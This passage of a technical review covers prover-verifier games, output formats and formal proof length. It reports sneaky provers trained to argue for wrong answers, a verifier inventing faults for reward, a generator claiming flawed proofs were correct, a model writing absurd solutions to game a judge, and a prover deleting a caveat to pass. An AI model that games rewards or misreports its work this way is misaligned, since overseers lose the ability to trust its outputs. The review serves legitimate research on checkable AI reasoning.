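Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They first train a *solver* to get right answers, then freeze its weights. A second model, the *translator*, rewrites the solver's work so that a verifier can check it. The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it sees the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. As before, the verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, and training alternates between the verifier and the translator.

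Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness requires the helpful prover to be right on every problem, which no real model is. Kim and Lee drop that requirement. Their theorem states that at equilibrium the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and that completeness and soundness hold.

The solver and translator were trained from Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model from 2023, and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B. The results below are for 1,024 test problems in the style of GSM8K.

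| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| The solver's work after translation | 56.9% |
| Single prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

By this measure, translation removes the tax almost completely. But the prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the translator can score 56.9% just by copying. The translated proofs matched the solver's answers 99.8% of the time, which shows that translation preserved the answers but not that it made the arguments easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test the proofs on people. They judged legibility from sample outputs, which generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

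One published sample suggests that a shorter proof is not always better. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the faithful translator's proof was wordy but included every calculation, ending with 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it stated that 42 books were lent yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's proof from the same round had the same two steps but gave the wrong answer, 126.

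The right and wrong proofs differ only in their last line, and a reader has to do the missing addition to tell them apart. The prompt told the faithful translator to make no logical leaps, but the reward did not check for them. In the numbered format from the pencil problem, a program could reject both proofs, because neither has a line that calculates the total.

The translator's reward can also favor more convincing proofs of wrong answers. In the theoretical game, the faithful translator gets a higher reward for making the solver's wrong answer more convincing. Kim and Lee changed this for training, so that a translator whose proof of a wrong answer scores above average loses points equal to its margin over the average. However, a translator that scores below average loses a flat 2 points. With four attempts at each problem and the scaling they used, the margin is at most about 1.7, so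 the translator still loses less if its proof of a wrong answer is slightly more convincing than average than if it is less convincing than average.

The 22.3% score in the ordinary game probably overstates the tax. The prover there had to write its proof immediately, while the translator could work from a finished solution. Kim and Lee say this lack of room to reason may have been another main cause of the low score. They also gave the sneaky prover the right answer, used a different training algorithm, and stopped at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. The gap of nearly 35 points is also much larger than the 20 points Kirchner and colleagues found, which suggests the set-up accounts for part of it.

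Even with better evidence, a translation might not show how the solver reached its answer, because the reward depends only on whether the translator keeps that answer, not the reasoning behind it. If the solver reached a right answer by a bad argument, the translator might replace the argument with a good one. That would help a reader who wants to know whether the answer is right, but mislead one who wants to know how the solver got there.

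### Training on full proofs

Both games need problems with known final answers, but many proofs have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to judge whole proofs written in ordinary language. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score, and a proof generator then learned to earn high scores from the verifier.

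At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the faults it reported. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier to check whether the reported faults were real. With its feedback, the average quality score of the first verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the second verifier also assigned these scores.

The generator has to assess its own proof as well. Its reward is

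R = 0.76P + 0.24S

P is the verifier's score for the proof. S is high only if the generator predicts that score accurately and describes the proof's faults correctly. A generator that writes a worthless proof gets 0.24 if it admits this and lists the faults accurately, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. Shao and colleagues added S because the generator tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

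The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results do not depend on the system's own verifier. They show that a prover can write rigorous proofs without a formal language, on problems far harder than those in GSM8K.

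They reveal less about legibility. Shao and colleagues describe no prover trained to deceive, and their generator started from the verifier's weights, so the verifier was not a weaker reader. Kirchner and colleagues had found that a verifier of the same size as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. They had also tried a version with no sneaky role, in which the prover's reward was the verifier's score. This made the verifiers somewhat harder to fool, but the contractors did not become noticeably better at judging the solutions. That result is weak evidence because it comes from the same flawed pilot study, but it suggests that solutions written to score well with a trained verifier may not be easier for people to check.

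### Keeping the verifier up to date

Shao and colleagues also retrained their verifier as the generator improved. Scoring new proofs by hand became slow as the errors grew subtler, so they had the verifier examine each proof many times and used the second verifier to confirm any faults it reported. In the last two rounds, this replaced human scoring entirely. They say that the automated scores agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks, but if the verifier missed a proof's faults every time, that proof would enter the training data scored as perfect.

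*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives a reason to accept this risk. Its method trains the generator and verifier together. When the researchers froze the verifier, its error rate rose as the generator changed, and results fell on all five sets of test problems. Freezing does less harm when the verifier does not decide the reward. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a frozen verifier comments on the generator's drafts, but the reward depends on whether the final answer is right. This raised the accuracy of the generator's first drafts by about 30% in relative terms. But the training rewards right answers and useful revisions, not arguments that are easier to check.

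*$V_1$* (2026) describes one way that training the two together can fail. A model learned to solve problems and judge solutions at the same time. If it could practise judging on pairs of wrong solutions, it was liable to start writing empty or absurd ones, because these were easy to mark as wrong and doing so earned a high reward. Using only pairs with at least one correct solution prevented this. Ease of checking is therefore a poor goal by itself. Kirchner and colleagues avoid the problem because their helpful prover gains nothing from a wrong answer, however easy it is to judge.

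Another experiment suggests that a verifier can learn to judge individual steps without anyone labelling them. *RL Tango* (2025) trained a verifier alongside a generator, using only whether final answers were right, and reports that the verifier gradually became accurate at judging steps. If this holds more widely, a prover could have an incentive to write clear steps even though nobody has defined what a step should look like.

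### Structure that emerges and structure that a designer imposes

A prover that develops its own way of writing can adapt to the subject and the reader. Nobody has to foresee which kinds of steps it will need, and a good argument isn't rejected because it lacks a heading or groups its brackets differently. The prover also doesn't lose accuracy by breaking the rules of a fixed format, though the legibility tax shows that it can still lose accuracy when the format is free.

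The emergent structure is only a learned tendency, however, and no program rejects a solution that departs from it. A solution can still contain any error that free text can, and a prover under pressure can drop a step, as the faithful translator did with the library books. The structure also depends on the verifier used in training, whereas a grammar stays the same however much the prover learns about the verifier. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier that was too small or too large, the structure got worse.

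A designer could also combine the two approaches by having a program check the calculations, as Zhong and colleagues did, and training a verifier for the rest. The verifier would then not have to learn arithmetic, and the sneaky prover would have to look for errors like the one about Shawna's age. Nobody in these experiments trained a prover against such a combination.

*LeanPRM* (2026) uses a strict format to train the verifier and leaves the prover free. It used Lean to label each step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then trained verifiers on the labels. The trained verifiers read prose and don't need Lean. On four of five tests, they did better than verifiers trained on PRM800K, a large collection of human judgments of individual steps. *LeanPRM* did not train verifiers on the same proofs with labels from a language model, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from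 Lean and how much from practice on proofs. The wrong steps in the data are also mistakes that Claude made by itself, and may cover a narrower range of errors than a verifier will meet. The paper leaves training provers against these verifiers to future work.

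## What an imposed format costs in accuracy

Training a prover to be checkable can lower its accuracy, and so can requiring it to write in a set format. The checker may reject good arguments for slips of notation, as the strict checker did when Arkoudas and Batzoglou marked the same proofs twice. The format may also make the model reason worse, so that it never finds the answer. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether this happens. Most of their experiments use JSON with one field for reasoning and another for the answer, which is much looser than a formal proof. They can show whether a light requirement lowers accuracy, but not how much a strict proof format would lower it.

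### The dispute over JSON

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with three degrees of restriction:

- JSON mode, a setting that makes the model produce valid JSON. Tam and colleagues assumed that it uses *constrained decoding*, which blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break a given grammar.
- Format instructions, where the prompt asks for JSON or a similar format but no software enforces it.
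- Conversion, where the model answers in ordinary language and then rewrites its answer in the format.

The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, Last Letter (join the last letters of four names) and Shuffled Objects (work out where things end up after a series of swaps). The four classification tasks included choosing a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases.

On the reasoning tasks, stricter formats generally did worse, but writing answers in free text and then converting them to the format did nearly as well as free text alone for most models. The table shows GSM8K scores with format instructions, without and then with a *schema*, which prescribes the fields.

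| Model | Free text | JSON without a schema | JSON with a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Some of these losses may come from malformed output rather than bad reasoning. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies on GSM8K were malformed, for example. But almost all of Llama's JSON replies on Last Letter were well formed, and it still scored 38 points lower than in free text. On classification, JSON mode did about as well as the alternatives and sometimes better, perhaps because it narrows the choice of answers.

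In a rebuttal titled *Say What You Mean*, Kurt of .txt, a company whose business is structured output, argued that Tam and colleagues had compared different prompts as well as different formats. One JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter contained the instruction to "use the tool" but named no tool, listed no fields and did not mention JSON. Kurt also objected to the study's use of a second language model to extract the final answers. On one set of recorded replies, the score was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the language model, and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

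Kurt then reran the reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B, using the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. Constrained decoding raised the score from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter, and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects. These gains are small, since Last Letter has 150 questions and four points there is only six questions. On GSM8K and Last Letter, the prompt asked for JSON in both conditions, so the comparison measures the effect of enforcing the format, not the effect of asking for it.

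Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, removed JSON from the free-text prompts and still confirmed Kurt's result for Llama 3 8B. With GPT-4o-mini, free text and constrained JSON scored within two points on GSM8K and Last Letter, but on Shuffled Objects free text scored 95.1% and constrained JSON 89.8%. With three worked examples in the prompt, that gap grew to 26.8 points (92.7% against 65.9%), and Castillo could not close it by improving the prompts.

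*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used causal inference to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the instructions. Judged by ordinary scores on eight reasoning tasks, structured output seemed to help GPT-4o in some cases, harm it in others and make no difference in the rest. The causal analysis found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. That analysis relies partly on an assumption about how the variables are related, and it could have missed small effects. Yuan and colleagues also found that o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

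### Measurements on newer models

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. When the prompt asked for a format, all six open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) lost an average of 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points in accuracy. GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, gained 1.2 to 2.5 points.

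A longer template can lower accuracy again. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a JSON schema with fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, the worked steps with checks, and the answer. On hard competition problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% in free text but 52.5% with the schema, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed, going from 89.3% to 88.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 AIME problems, a difference of seven problems, which could be chance.

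Haiku lost accuracy mostly because nearly half of its JSON replies hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. It scored 84.0% when Fan raised the limit to 8,192. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it hardly helped, so its loss of accuracy must have another cause. Sonnet's result is less reliable than it looks, because two later runs with the full schema scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to changes in the provider's service, since Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed the same.

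*Prove What You Can* (2026) tested a format closer to the ones a verifier would need. Its schema has entries for goals, derivations and verdicts, and each entry begins with a free-text reasoning field. The models included DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.3. With this schema, accuracy was within 0.1 points of free reasoning on ProverQA, the collection of logic puzzles used to train PRoSFI, and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the other datasets.

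On this evidence, a light format reduces a capable model's accuracy little or not at all if the model has room to reason. A small model's accuracy can fall a lot, especially with a long template.

### Where the losses come from

A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the answer cannot help the model find it. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, in JSON mode on Last Letter, put the answer field before the reasoning field in every reply. Leaving out the reasoning field also lowers accuracy. GPT-4o scored 17.0% on Fan's hard problems when the schema had only an answer field, and 58.7% when it also had one for reasoning. An explanation written after the answer is also weaker evidence for a verifier, since it can only justify an answer already given.

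Even a format with a reasoning field may shorten the model's reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-text replies to the same questions. Right answers most often became wrong where the two replies differed most in length, whichever was longer.

Unfamiliar syntax can also reduce accuracy. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) trained two very small models to turn pizza orders into structured data, using six notations for the same content. Two of the notations have the same structure and almost the same length in tokens, but one uses "+cheese" and the other "extra cheese". The larger model got 79.7% of orders right with the symbols and 87.5% with the words. Parsing an order takes little reasoning, but the result suggests that an argument format should mark its parts with ordinary words such as "premise"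 and "because".

Some apparent losses, such as Kurt's example of the unnamed tool, come from the experiment itself. In a first run described in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), Qwen3-8B scored only 27% on GSM8K in free text, though it normally scores about 92%. Its thinking mode was on, and the long reasoning used up the token limit before the model reached an answer.

Researchers still disagree about constrained decoding. Lee and colleagues found that asking open-weight models for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and that enforcing the format lowered them by another 1.6. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that having to reply in a data format made models' answers slightly more conventional even on prompts that take no reasoning, such as "Name a tree".

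Verma found the opposite pattern on 200 GSM8K problems. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by less than six points and improved it for two of three models. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. By contrast, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) report in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcement matched or improved accuracy across the open-weight models they tested, as long as the prompt and expected format stayed the same. Some of the gain came from hints in the grammar, such as the fact that a Last Letter answer has exactly four letters.

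These results can all be true of the models tested. Lee and colleagues also found a rare, severe drop: GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on mathematics under an enforced XML grammar because it wrote placeholders where the answers belonged. Enforcing a format usually has little effect on accuracy but can greatly reduce it with a particular model and grammar, so designers need to test the combination they plan to use.

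### How blocking tokens distorts the output

At each step, constrained decoding checks only whether the text so far can still be completed in the format. *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that this check does not account for how likely the model is to complete the text that way.

Suppose a model starts its reply with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. It then writes a valid ending with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. If nobody intervenes, the two kinds of valid reply have these probabilities:

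- Valid reply starting with A: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- Valid reply starting with B: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

So A starts 0.009 ÷ 0.099, or about 9%, of the valid replies. Suppose software blocks invalid tokens. Both openings can still lead to a valid reply, so the software blocks neither, and the model still chooses A 90% of the time. After A, it must write an ending it would almost never have chosen. Every reply is now valid, but 90% of them start with A instead of about 9%.

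*AdapTrack* (2025) aims to enforce a format without changing the relative probabilities that the model gives to valid replies. Doing this exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all the valid ways to continue, which is generally impractical. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a small example with strings of five digits, each 0 or 1, all equally likely. The grammar allows anything after an initial 1 but only zeros after an initial 0. That leaves 17 valid strings, so 00000 should appear 1/17 of the time, but with blocking it appears half the time because every string that starts with 0 is forced to become 00000.

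Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless prove that blocking cannot make the correct answer less likely. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. Blocking the others divides the probability of each permitted token by Zₜ, so the probability of a correct answer with T tokens becomes

P(correct answer) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so the probability cannot fall. The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer and that the model has already finished reasoning. It therefore applies to a final answer but not to an argument the model works out inside the format. Nguyen and colleagues say that formats that restrict the reasoning itself can either raise or lower accuracy.

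The proof is consistent with the example. Suppose each opening has one valid reply, and the reply starting with B is right. Blocking raises the probability of the right reply from 9% to 10%, but it raises that of a valid but wrong reply from 0.9% to 90%. Without blocking, about 90% of replies would be invalid, and a checker would reject them unread. Retrying until a reply was valid would produce the right one about 91% of the time and take about ten attempts on average. Blocking can therefore turn easily detected failures into valid but wrong replies.

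These numbers are deliberately extreme. If a model already follows the format nearly every time, the permitted tokens have almost all the probability, so blocking the others changes very little.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely first and apply the format only to what it writes afterwards, so that it doesn't have to solve the problem and follow the format at the same time.

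Developers can let a model reason before imposing a format by calling it a second time to rewrite its answer, or by using a reasoning model that thinks before it replies. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) proposes switching on constrained decoding within a single reply, once the reasoning is finished. Nguyen and colleagues report that this adds fewer than 15 tokens, while a second call nearly doubles the token count.

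Lee and colleagues compared these approaches with writing everything in one pass, across 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format. A second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 combinations and reduced it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Thinking first gave a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but significantly reduced accuracy in 11 combinations. In Fan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored 37.4% when it reasoned inside the schema and 56.7% when it reasoned first, close to its 59.6% in free text.

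The remedy reduces the loss of accuracy but takes more computation, much as Ugare and Chandra's template made Opus take more steps. As with Kim and Lee's translator, the formatted argument may not be the one that led the model to its answer, so a verifier should judge the formatted part on its own merits. Most of this evidence concerns formats with only a few fields. Rewriting free reasoning as a derivation that names a rule at every step is much more work, and a model may make new mistakes while doing it.

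### Counting the accepted answers

Accuracy measures how often the prover is right. People who rely on a verifier use only the answers it accepts, so they need to know how many of those are wrong. This table uses invented figures to show the difference.

| | Free text | Strict format |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's answers that are right | 80% | 60% |
| Right answers that the verifier accepts | 95% | 95% |
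| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | 30% | 2% |
| All answers that the verifier accepts | 82% | 58% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 7.3% | 1.4% |

Out of 1,000 questions, the verifier accepts 760 right answers and 60 wrong ones when the prover writes free text, and 570 right answers and 8 wrong ones when it uses the strict format. The prover is 20 points less accurate in the strict format, but an accepted answer is only about a fifth as likely to be wrong.

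With the strict format, the verifier accepts 190 fewer right answers and 52 fewer wrong ones. If rejecting an answer does no harm beyond the lost benefit, this trade is worthwhile when one accepted error does more harm than about 3.7 accepted right answers do good. It would be a poor trade if the format did not make errors easier to catch. If the verifier still accepted 30% of wrong answers, about 17% of the accepted answers would be wrong, because the prover makes more mistakes in the strict format. For that share to be lower than with free text, the verifier has to accept fewer than about 11% of the wrong answers in that format.

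The 2% also covers only the mistakes this prover makes now, and it could rise if the prover trained against the verifier.

Ahmed and colleagues measured a simple version of this trade-off, in which the software accepts every well-formed pizza order, and they call a well-formed but wrong order a silent error. With the larger model, the terse symbolic notation was less accurate than the bracketed notation supplied with the dataset (79.7% against 85.8%) but produced fewer silent errors (8.3% of all orders against 10.3%). The smaller model showed the same pattern, but the larger model's difference in silent errors is about as big as the variation between training runs. The notation in ordinary words did best on both measures, with 87.5% of orders right and 4.5% silently wrong, so a well-chosen format can reduce silent errors without losing accuracy.

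*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that take orders, recorded unsafe acceptances separately from accuracy. Requiring a schema reduced Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe acceptance from 13.3% to 8.3%, which was statistically significant. Its accuracy rose from 31.7% to 36.0%, but that could be due to chance, so someone comparing only accuracy could have concluded that the schema made no difference.

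## Which arguments a strict format shuts out

A prover may have a good argument for the right answer but be unable to submit it, because the format can't express the argument or because the argument would be too long to write in that format. For a few formats, mathematicians have proved how long certain arguments must be.

### Pigeons and holes

If eleven pigeons fly into ten holes, at least two must share a hole. Most people accept this *pigeonhole principle* at once, but it is very hard to prove in *resolution*, one of the simplest formats in logic.

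Every line of a resolution proof is a *clause*, a list of alternatives joined by "or". The only rule is to infer "P or Q" from "P or x" and "Q or not x". To prove a claim, the prover assumes the opposite and applies the rule until it reaches the empty clause, which has no alternatives left and so cannot be true. Logicians call the complete list of clauses a *refutation*.

The smallest case has two pigeons and one hole. Let a mean that the first pigeon is in the hole, and b that the second one is. The prover assumes that both pigeons are in the hole and that they don't share it:

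1. a
2. b
3. not a, or not b
4. not b (from 1 and 3)
5. the empty clause (from 2 and 4)

With n holes and n + 1 pigeons, the assumptions take up (n + 1) + n²(n + 1)/2 clauses, which is 9 for two holes and 561 for ten. The problem stays fairly short, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest refutation grows exponentially with the number of holes. A program can check any step quickly, but with enough holes there are more steps than any computer could write down. Roughly speaking, a clause can list where particular pigeons might be but can't state how many holes are full, so the proof has to work through a vast number of arrangements.

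Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that the proof becomes short if the prover may define new terms. Take three pigeons, A, B and C, and two holes, and write A1 for "A is in hole 1". Cook's method defines two new statements:

- A* means A1, or both A2 and C1
- B* means B1, or both B2 and C1

In other words, C leaves, and whichever pigeon was in hole 2 takes C's place in hole 1. A* must be true, because if A is in hole 2, C can't be there and must be in hole 1. B* must be true for the same reason. But A* and B* can't both be true unless two pigeons already shared a hole. This is the case of two pigeons and one hole again, which takes two more steps. In general, each round of definitions removes one pigeon and one hole, and the length of the proof grows only about as fast as n⁴.

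The definitions have to build on one another, and each mentions three statements from the previous round. With eleven holes, a definition from the tenth and last round, written out in full, would mention 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of the original statements. O'Connor's CBCL, which expands every definition and caps the result at 8,192 characters, would reject such a definition. A limit that protects the verifier from overload can therefore exclude the definitions that make a proof short.

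Longer lines can also solve the problem. In ordinary textbook systems, a line may be any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that these systems have proofs of polynomial length without new definitions, because such formulas can express counting.

### Checking a proof without reading all of it

A verifier may be able to check a refutation that is too long for it to read. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) describes ResCertify, a protocol in which a powerful machine encodes the refutation as polynomials and the verifier asks for their values at random points. If the number system is large enough, two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a tiny fraction of points, so a few random questions will very probably expose a bad step. The verifier uses some questions to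 check that the encoding has the right form and others to check that the steps follow. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the original formula, but only with the logarithm of the length of the refutation.

Czerner and colleagues tried this on formulas with up to 250 variables. The verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary proof checker, but the provers took about 150 times as long as a standard solver.

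The protocol needs either two provers that can't exchange information or one that the verifier trusts to answer certain questions without regard to earlier ones. The verifier can't confirm either condition. Czerner and colleagues therefore recommend the protocol for catching faulty machines (safety) but not for catching provers that collude to deceive (security). Someone also has to produce the refutation first, which nobody can do for the pigeonhole principle with many holes.

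### How long formal proofs are

Lean lets a prover define new concepts and cite earlier theorems, so Haken's result doesn't apply to it. A Lean proof can use one line to cite the pigeonhole principle from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Even so, formal proofs are usually much longer than the ones mathematicians write for each other.

In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes using AI to translate his own research into Lean. A 145-page paper became 270,000 lines of code, or about 1,860 lines per page. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*.

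Until recently, proofs of this length would have been out of reach. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a team of mathematicians took 19 months, from December 2020 to July 2022, to formalize one difficult proof (Lee 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*). Armstrong's paper took about 36 hours. Anthropic's agents wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and by November the company said it could do the same work in 30 hours. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, took about 88 hours to find and 17 to formalize and verify, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

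The length of a formal proof also depends heavily on how it is written. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. Five days later, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* reports, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines. Both versions have passed checks by several independent programs, but mathematicians have not yet given the result final recognition.

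ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only 6.6% of the original code was the final argument. The rest built the tools it needed, many of them established theory that Mathlib lacked. Volunteers tried deleting code that the final theorem didn't use, but this removed only about 8%, and the result never compiled. Sernau replaced all the definitions with what they stood for, which gave him one long, flat proof. He simplified that and then packed it into definitions again. Some parts needed new arguments. Building and checking the proof went from taking 21 hours on a powerful server to one or two hours on an ordinary machine.

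Even the compact version is hard for people to check. Reading at a line a second, which is far too fast to follow the mathematics, would take about 200 days without a break for the original and 21 hours for the compact version. In effect, only programs can verify proofs of this size. People can still study a separately written explanation. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has started one that is 265 pages long so far and still has gaps.

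Missing background theory is a more general obstacle. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) gave AI models 341 theorems from advanced mathematics, each with a proof in ordinary language to translate into Lean. Success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether a model could build the definitions and intermediate results that Mathlib lacked. So Lean mainly disadvantages arguments in subjects whose foundations nobody has formalized yet, and this disadvantage should shrink as libraries grow. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor say the basic prompts in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (dated November 2026) can formalize any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond Mathlib.

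Cost has kept formal proof out of most software too. In the Superinteressante interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura recalls that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography.

### The share of AI mathematics with a formal proof

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says that the company formalized many of the proofs in Lean and will add more formalizations as it obtains them. OpenAI warned that some of the results without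 a formal proof could contain errors.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which takes the figure from OpenAI's repository. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. The two figures may measure different things, or OpenAI may have added proofs between the two reports.

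On either count, a verifier that accepted only Lean would have rejected more than half of the results. Most of these are probably sound. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs without Lean verification. The missing Lean proofs don't show that Lean can't express these arguments, since nobody had formalized them by the time of the release and some may turn out to be wrong.

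Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. All three belonged to a cluster without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. Lean would not have accepted the invalid argument. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

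For a release like this one, a designer can have the verifier accept the formal proofs now and hold the informal ones until somebody formalizes them, instead of rejecting or trusting them all. The strict format then delays a correct informal argument without losing it, though this is little help to someone who needs an answer today.

### A deliberately small language

Some designers exclude arguments on purpose. Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, wanted a language that a small model on a home computer could write reliably. They considered full first-order logic a poor choice because its syntax is easy to get wrong and it allows a very wide range of statements. Their language can do little more than put a limited number of things in order. It can express that one thing comes before or after another, that something has a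 fixed position, or that everything of one type comes before everything of another type.

Suppose Ann finished a race before Bob, and Cy came second. The model writes before(Ann, Bob) and position(Cy, 2). A program checks that these statements are based on the problem's text, and a solver finds the order that satisfies them: Ann, Cy, Bob. In this language, no two runners can share a position, a rule that a resolution proof would have to state for every pair.

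The language has no functions, no statements about unlimited collections and no general background knowledge. It can't express "a quarter of all the pencils", so it can't state the pencil problem. These limits allow a solver to do all the reasoning, and a reviewer to tell whether an answer came from the model's translation, from the expansion of rules about types, or from the solver's search.

Ramírez and Alvarez tested this with the small model Qwen3-4B on 120 ordering problems they had generated. Having the model translate each problem once and leaving the rest to the solver gave the right answer on 98.3% of them, compared with 70.0% for a majority vote over five of the model's own answers. On 120 logical-deduction problems adapted from a public test, the solver method scored 93.3% and the majority vote 28.3%.

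These problems all suit the language, so the results can't show how many of the questions people ask could be written in it. The results also didn't hold for every model and type of problem. On problems with rules about types, Qwen3-4B did better when it simply answered, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, often failed to produce a usable translation. Ramírez and Alvarez also warn that when the language can't express what a problem means, the solver may make an answer look more rigorous without making it more correct.

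### Arguments that do not break into steps

Some arguments would be hard to fit into any list of checkable steps, however rich the language. A radiologist who sees a fracture in an X-ray can't write down premises that imply the bone is broken. The best a format can do is require the arguer to say where to look, as in Anil and colleagues' game, where the prover sends the coordinates of a blue plus sign. That works only if the verifier can recognize what is there.

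Arguments that weigh evidence pose a different difficulty because one new fact can overturn a good argument, whereas in ordinary logic a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. A format can allow for new facts by using probabilities, but the probabilities need their own justification.

Suppose three witnesses say that a car was red, and each statement is three times as likely if the car was red as if it wasn't. Starting from even odds, the calculation is

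1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

If the three witnesses are independent, the odds that the car was red are 27 to 1, or about 96%. But if two of them were only repeating what the first had told them, their statements add nothing, and the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. The arithmetic is correct in both versions, so checking it with a calculator wouldn't settle whether the witnesses are independent.

A program can check even less in matters of judgement. A template can make a prover list the considerations for and against the claim that a driver took reasonable care, but there is no agreed rule for weighing them. A strict format might also push the prover to leave out whatever the format can't express. This happened in Feng and colleagues' tax example, where the argument passed once the prover deleted its caveat about jurisdiction.

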